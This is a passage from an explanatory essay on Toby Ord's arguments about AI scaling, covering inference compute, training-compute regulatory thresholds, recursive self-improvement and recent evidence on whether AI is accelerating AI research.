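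McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more tasks than older ones, and on four of six tests they used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Making a model larger may not by itself reduce token use. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models of different sizes from one family based on DeepSeek's R1. The larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing returns, but showed no systematic improvement in token use.

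*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for why the newest models keep improving over a wider range of reasoning lengths. Early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving at around the length they had seen in training. Tillman argues that some newer models could be trained on tasks that almost never take more than 100,000 tokens and still keep improving at a million or more. He calls this "compute extrapolation". He thinks companies began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training.

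If Tillman is right, companies can extend what a model can do without paying for equally long training runs. But someone must still pay for the million tokens each time. This fits Ord's view that progress would depend increasingly on inference, although he expected the cost to slow progress more than it has so far.

### Rules based on training compute

Many proposals for governing AI assume that a model's danger depends on how much compute went into training it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Ord argues in the Forethought governance paper that inference scaling undermines such thresholds. As a rule of thumb, he counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls below both thresholds. Give it 10,000 times more inference, which is four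 factors of ten, and it performs like a model trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

or roughly 10²⁷, which is above both.

In early 2025 Ord thought the main protection was that models stopped benefiting from extra inference long before this point. The results from AISI and Tillman suggest that this protection has weakened, at least for cybersecurity. They also make it harder to rely on testing models directly instead, since a test with a small token budget can make a dangerous model look safe. But the flat results on HealthBench show that the 0.7 rule doesn't hold for every task.

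Regulators could count inference compute towards the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend partly on how people used the model. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

### Fewer copies and less valuable weights

Other effects of expensive inference could make AI easier to manage. The chips used to train a leading model can later run many copies of it, millions by Dario Amodei's estimate. If each copy needs 100 times more compute, a company that could have run a million copies on the first day can run only 10,000. The first systems to match people at a given job might even cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. The reanalysis of METR's data makes such a delay less likely in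 software, where models already do many tasks for a small fraction of the human cost.

Stealing a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, would also become less worthwhile, because the thief would save the cost of training but still have to pay for inference. The same applies to anyone who downloads an openly published model. This argument is strongest for large-scale use. A criminal who needs only one successful cyberattack could spend heavily on it, and Ord notes that someone with only a few questions can afford enormous amounts of inference.

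Governments might also lose a way to track AI development. Training works best in one very large data centre, which is hard to hide and needs a great deal of electricity, but companies can spread inference across many smaller sites.

### Progress inside the laboratory

Extra inference has a different effect if companies use it to train their next model. A model that reasons at length can produce better answers than it could give immediately, and a company can train a new model to give those better answers directly. The new model can then reason at length and produce better answers still. Some of Ord's critics made a related point about his cost argument, that a company may pay for long reasoning once, during training, and then sell the improvement cheaply.

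DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way in 2017. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used it to examine thousands of continuations and choose better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours the system could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network played at about the level of a human professional even without search.

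Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord says it is "not at all clear" that the method would work for general language models. It might soon stop producing gains, or need ever larger models. If it did work, a company's models could improve quickly without anyone outside knowing. He reads the EU's rules as requiring oversight of a model only when the company deploys it. He therefore thinks governments should require companies to disclose what they plan to build next and what their best models, including unreleased ones, can already do.

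## Will AI progress slow down or speed up?

Ord made his clearest forecast in February 2026, in a discussion thread he hosted with Tremlett. Adding more chips had driven much of AI's progress since 2020, and he expected this "tail-wind" to halve. He thought scaling would still help, but would no longer be the main thing that sets the pace of progress or decides which company leads. Ben West asked whether the tail-wind would halve again with every generation of models. Ord replied that he had no such formula in mind, because pre-training, RL and inference each follow their own course.

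Ord predicted only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, because companies could still increase RL compute roughly tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

Ord's timelines are not especially long, even with a slowdown in scaling. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance on either side. He thinks the range should be this wide because well-informed experts disagree so much, and he warns that a single year conveys almost nothing about such a forecast.

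*The Scaling Paradox* leaves open two ways the slowdown Ord expects could end. AI could begin to improve itself, or a learning method could make much better use of compute. The early end of the range depends on AI improving itself. If transformative AI came within two years, Ord would bet that a company had recklessly set off a process of self-improvement.

### Successive S-curves and cheaper progress

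Technologies often improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A long trend can continue if a new curve starts as the old one flattens. Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, worked like this. AI has already moved from pre-training to RL and longer reasoning. A critic can therefore agree with Ord about each method and still expect the overall trend to continue.

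Ord accepts that this may happen and says he is pointing out the limits of the current methods. But nobody knows whether the next method will arrive in time, so he thinks the limits should still make people expect less help from scaling. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his forecast hard to test. When West asked whether steady progress through the end of 2026 would be evidence of a new S-curve, Ord mostly pointed to 2027. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, which a benchmark that ignores cost would not reveal.

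Progress also doesn't depend entirely on larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year while its cost grows 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. According to the estimates Ord uses, better algorithms also triple effective compute each year. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by about 4.3 a year even if spending stays flat.

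| What happens to compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fivefold a year, as now | 15 times | 10 months |
| Grows half as fast (2.2-fold a year) | 6.7 times | 1.2 years |
| Spending stays flat, chips get cheaper | 4.3 times | 1.6 years |
| Stays constant, only algorithms improve | 3 times | 2.1 years |

The second row is one way to quantify Ord's forecast. If the contribution from compute halves and algorithms keep improving as before, effective compute grows about 30% more slowly, measured in factors of ten per year. Even with flat spending, progress would clearly slow but be far from halting. Effective compute would grow a little more than half as fast as it does now, and at the 2020 exponent the loss would fall by about 7% a year instead of 13%.

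### Algorithms that work better at scale

The table assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute grew more slowly. It also relies on Ord's claim that a better algorithm lowers the constant in front of the scaling law without changing the exponent. Neither assumption holds for algorithms that save more compute in larger training runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example based on "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Suppose it makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute also multiplies the efficiency gain by about 1.29, so effective compute grows 12.9-fold. The exponent in the 2020 scaling law would rise from 0.050 to about 0.056, and halving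 the loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million.

So Ord's claim isn't true of every algorithm. In this example, though, the correction only changes his 20th power to an 18th power, which is still a very poor return. The correction also ties algorithmic progress to scaling, because if companies stop building larger models, they no longer get the extra savings that larger models bring. The lower rows of the table would then be too optimistic.

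Small experiments do show slower algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested the models on ten fairly easy tasks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with the threefold that Ord cites. Savings that appear only at larger scales and methods that companies keep secret could each explain part of the gap.

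### When would AI research feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion would need AI progress to accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, because nobody can build data centres as quickly as software can change. Many models of this process depend on one number:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Suppose AI systems do all the research and *r* is 1.2. Doubling research effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as much AI research, which brings a larger gain, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before, and the process fades.

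Scale-dependent algorithms make *r* look higher than it is. Past estimates of efficiency include savings that appeared only because companies kept adding compute, and during a software-only explosion they could not add much. Davidson shows how a company could correct for this by testing new algorithms at the old scale. In his hypothetical example, the company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, an apparent efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. When the new algorithms are run on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5 times.

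Davidson concludes that scale dependence makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but probably only slightly, because he guesses that companies compare models only a few months apart. In his example, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would drop to 1.1 and still imply an explosion, while 1.2 would drop to 0.9 and imply none. How much the correction matters depends on how close *r* is to 1. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle this.

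Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues, much as Ord does, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources and that each advance is harder to find than the last. Even a loop this weak would add to progress. If every improvement led to a further one a fifth as large, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25. That is 25% more progress than without the loop, but it would not run away. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he stresses that better data could prove him wrong.

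### OpenAI's loss record

In November, Pachocki published some of that data, the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain place the break in the trend in February 2026, the month Ord made his forecast. The loss fell by less than 0.1 in the more than three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The later drop is enough to raise the probability a model typically assigns to the correct token by about 13%.

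Ord had written that adding chips was "running out of steam for pretraining", and he was right about OpenAI's recent past. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and longer reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. But the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so Ord was wrong to expect the stall to continue. His other prediction in the same thread, that companies would go back to getting what they could out of pre-training, held up better.

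Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress if OpenAI did not correct for it. This might explain part of the flat stretch, but it would not explain a steep fall that began two years later.

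Even a perfectly measured curve could not settle the argument about returns, because its horizontal axis shows dates, not how fast effective compute grew. Machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as proof that pre-training still works, but would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the exponent stayed the same, a sevenfold faster fall would require raising the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had grown only 1.5-fold a year during the flat period, growth of about 17-fold a year (1.5⁷) would be enough to explain the change. If it had already been growing fourfold a year, the company would have needed growth of about 16,000-fold a year (4⁷), so something else must have improved.

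Outsiders don't know which explanation is closer to the truth, but the forum user gw (2026) makes a good case for the first in *gw's Shortform*. gw writes that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems and then used the better methods and spare compute that had built up. In that case, the flat stretch doesn't show what more compute could have done, and the steep fall is partly a one-off. The loss should then soon start to fall more slowly again. If it keeps falling at the 2026 rate, this explanation is wrong.

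Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and it also falls over time. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. That would combine both of Ord's ways out of poor returns to compute.

### Did abilities accelerate as well?

Pre-training loss and capability have not moved together. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference he attributes largely to RL. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's similar index both stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis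 from METR researchers that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR reviewed the researchers' note less thoroughly than its usual research.

Steady progress on these measures is still very fast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Larger inference budgets could explain some of this growth, as Ord expected, but horizons grew about as fast when the reanalysis of METR's runs capped spending.

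The rate at which METR's time horizons double seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

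It is less clear that success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the current level of ability.

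Ord had given a reason to expect such a gap. He thinks benchmarks have become less representative of other tasks, because RL needs checkable answers and companies concentrate on the skills they care about. This fits an earlier finding by Epoch AI that progress accelerated on most of its measures when reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests companies had not focused their RL on such tasks.

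### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence for Ord's idea that self-improvement could offer a way around poor returns to compute comes from Anthropic, which gave METR extensive access in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

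Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

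The compounding is the doubtful step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compares each company's scores on the ECI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025 and has since been roughly constant. The two doublings did not combine to quadruple the rate at the leading edge of the whole industry. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from large-scale RL as OpenAI, only a year later. This would explain Anthropic's doubling without any self-improvement, and would imply that its rate will stay where it is, whereas an explosion requires the rate to keep rising.

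Davidson takes METR's result more seriously than this, but does not think it settles the matter. In *Updates from METR report* (2026) he breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is harder to judge, because researchers also need compute for experiments. A doubling of speed without a matching jump in compute rules out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck, but it could still appear later. The third step looks only a little stronger.

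He has shortened his timelines considerably and moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, though he says it "could go either way". Even if progress never becomes self-reinforcing, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. That alone would more than offset the 30% slower growth in effective compute shown in the second row of the table.
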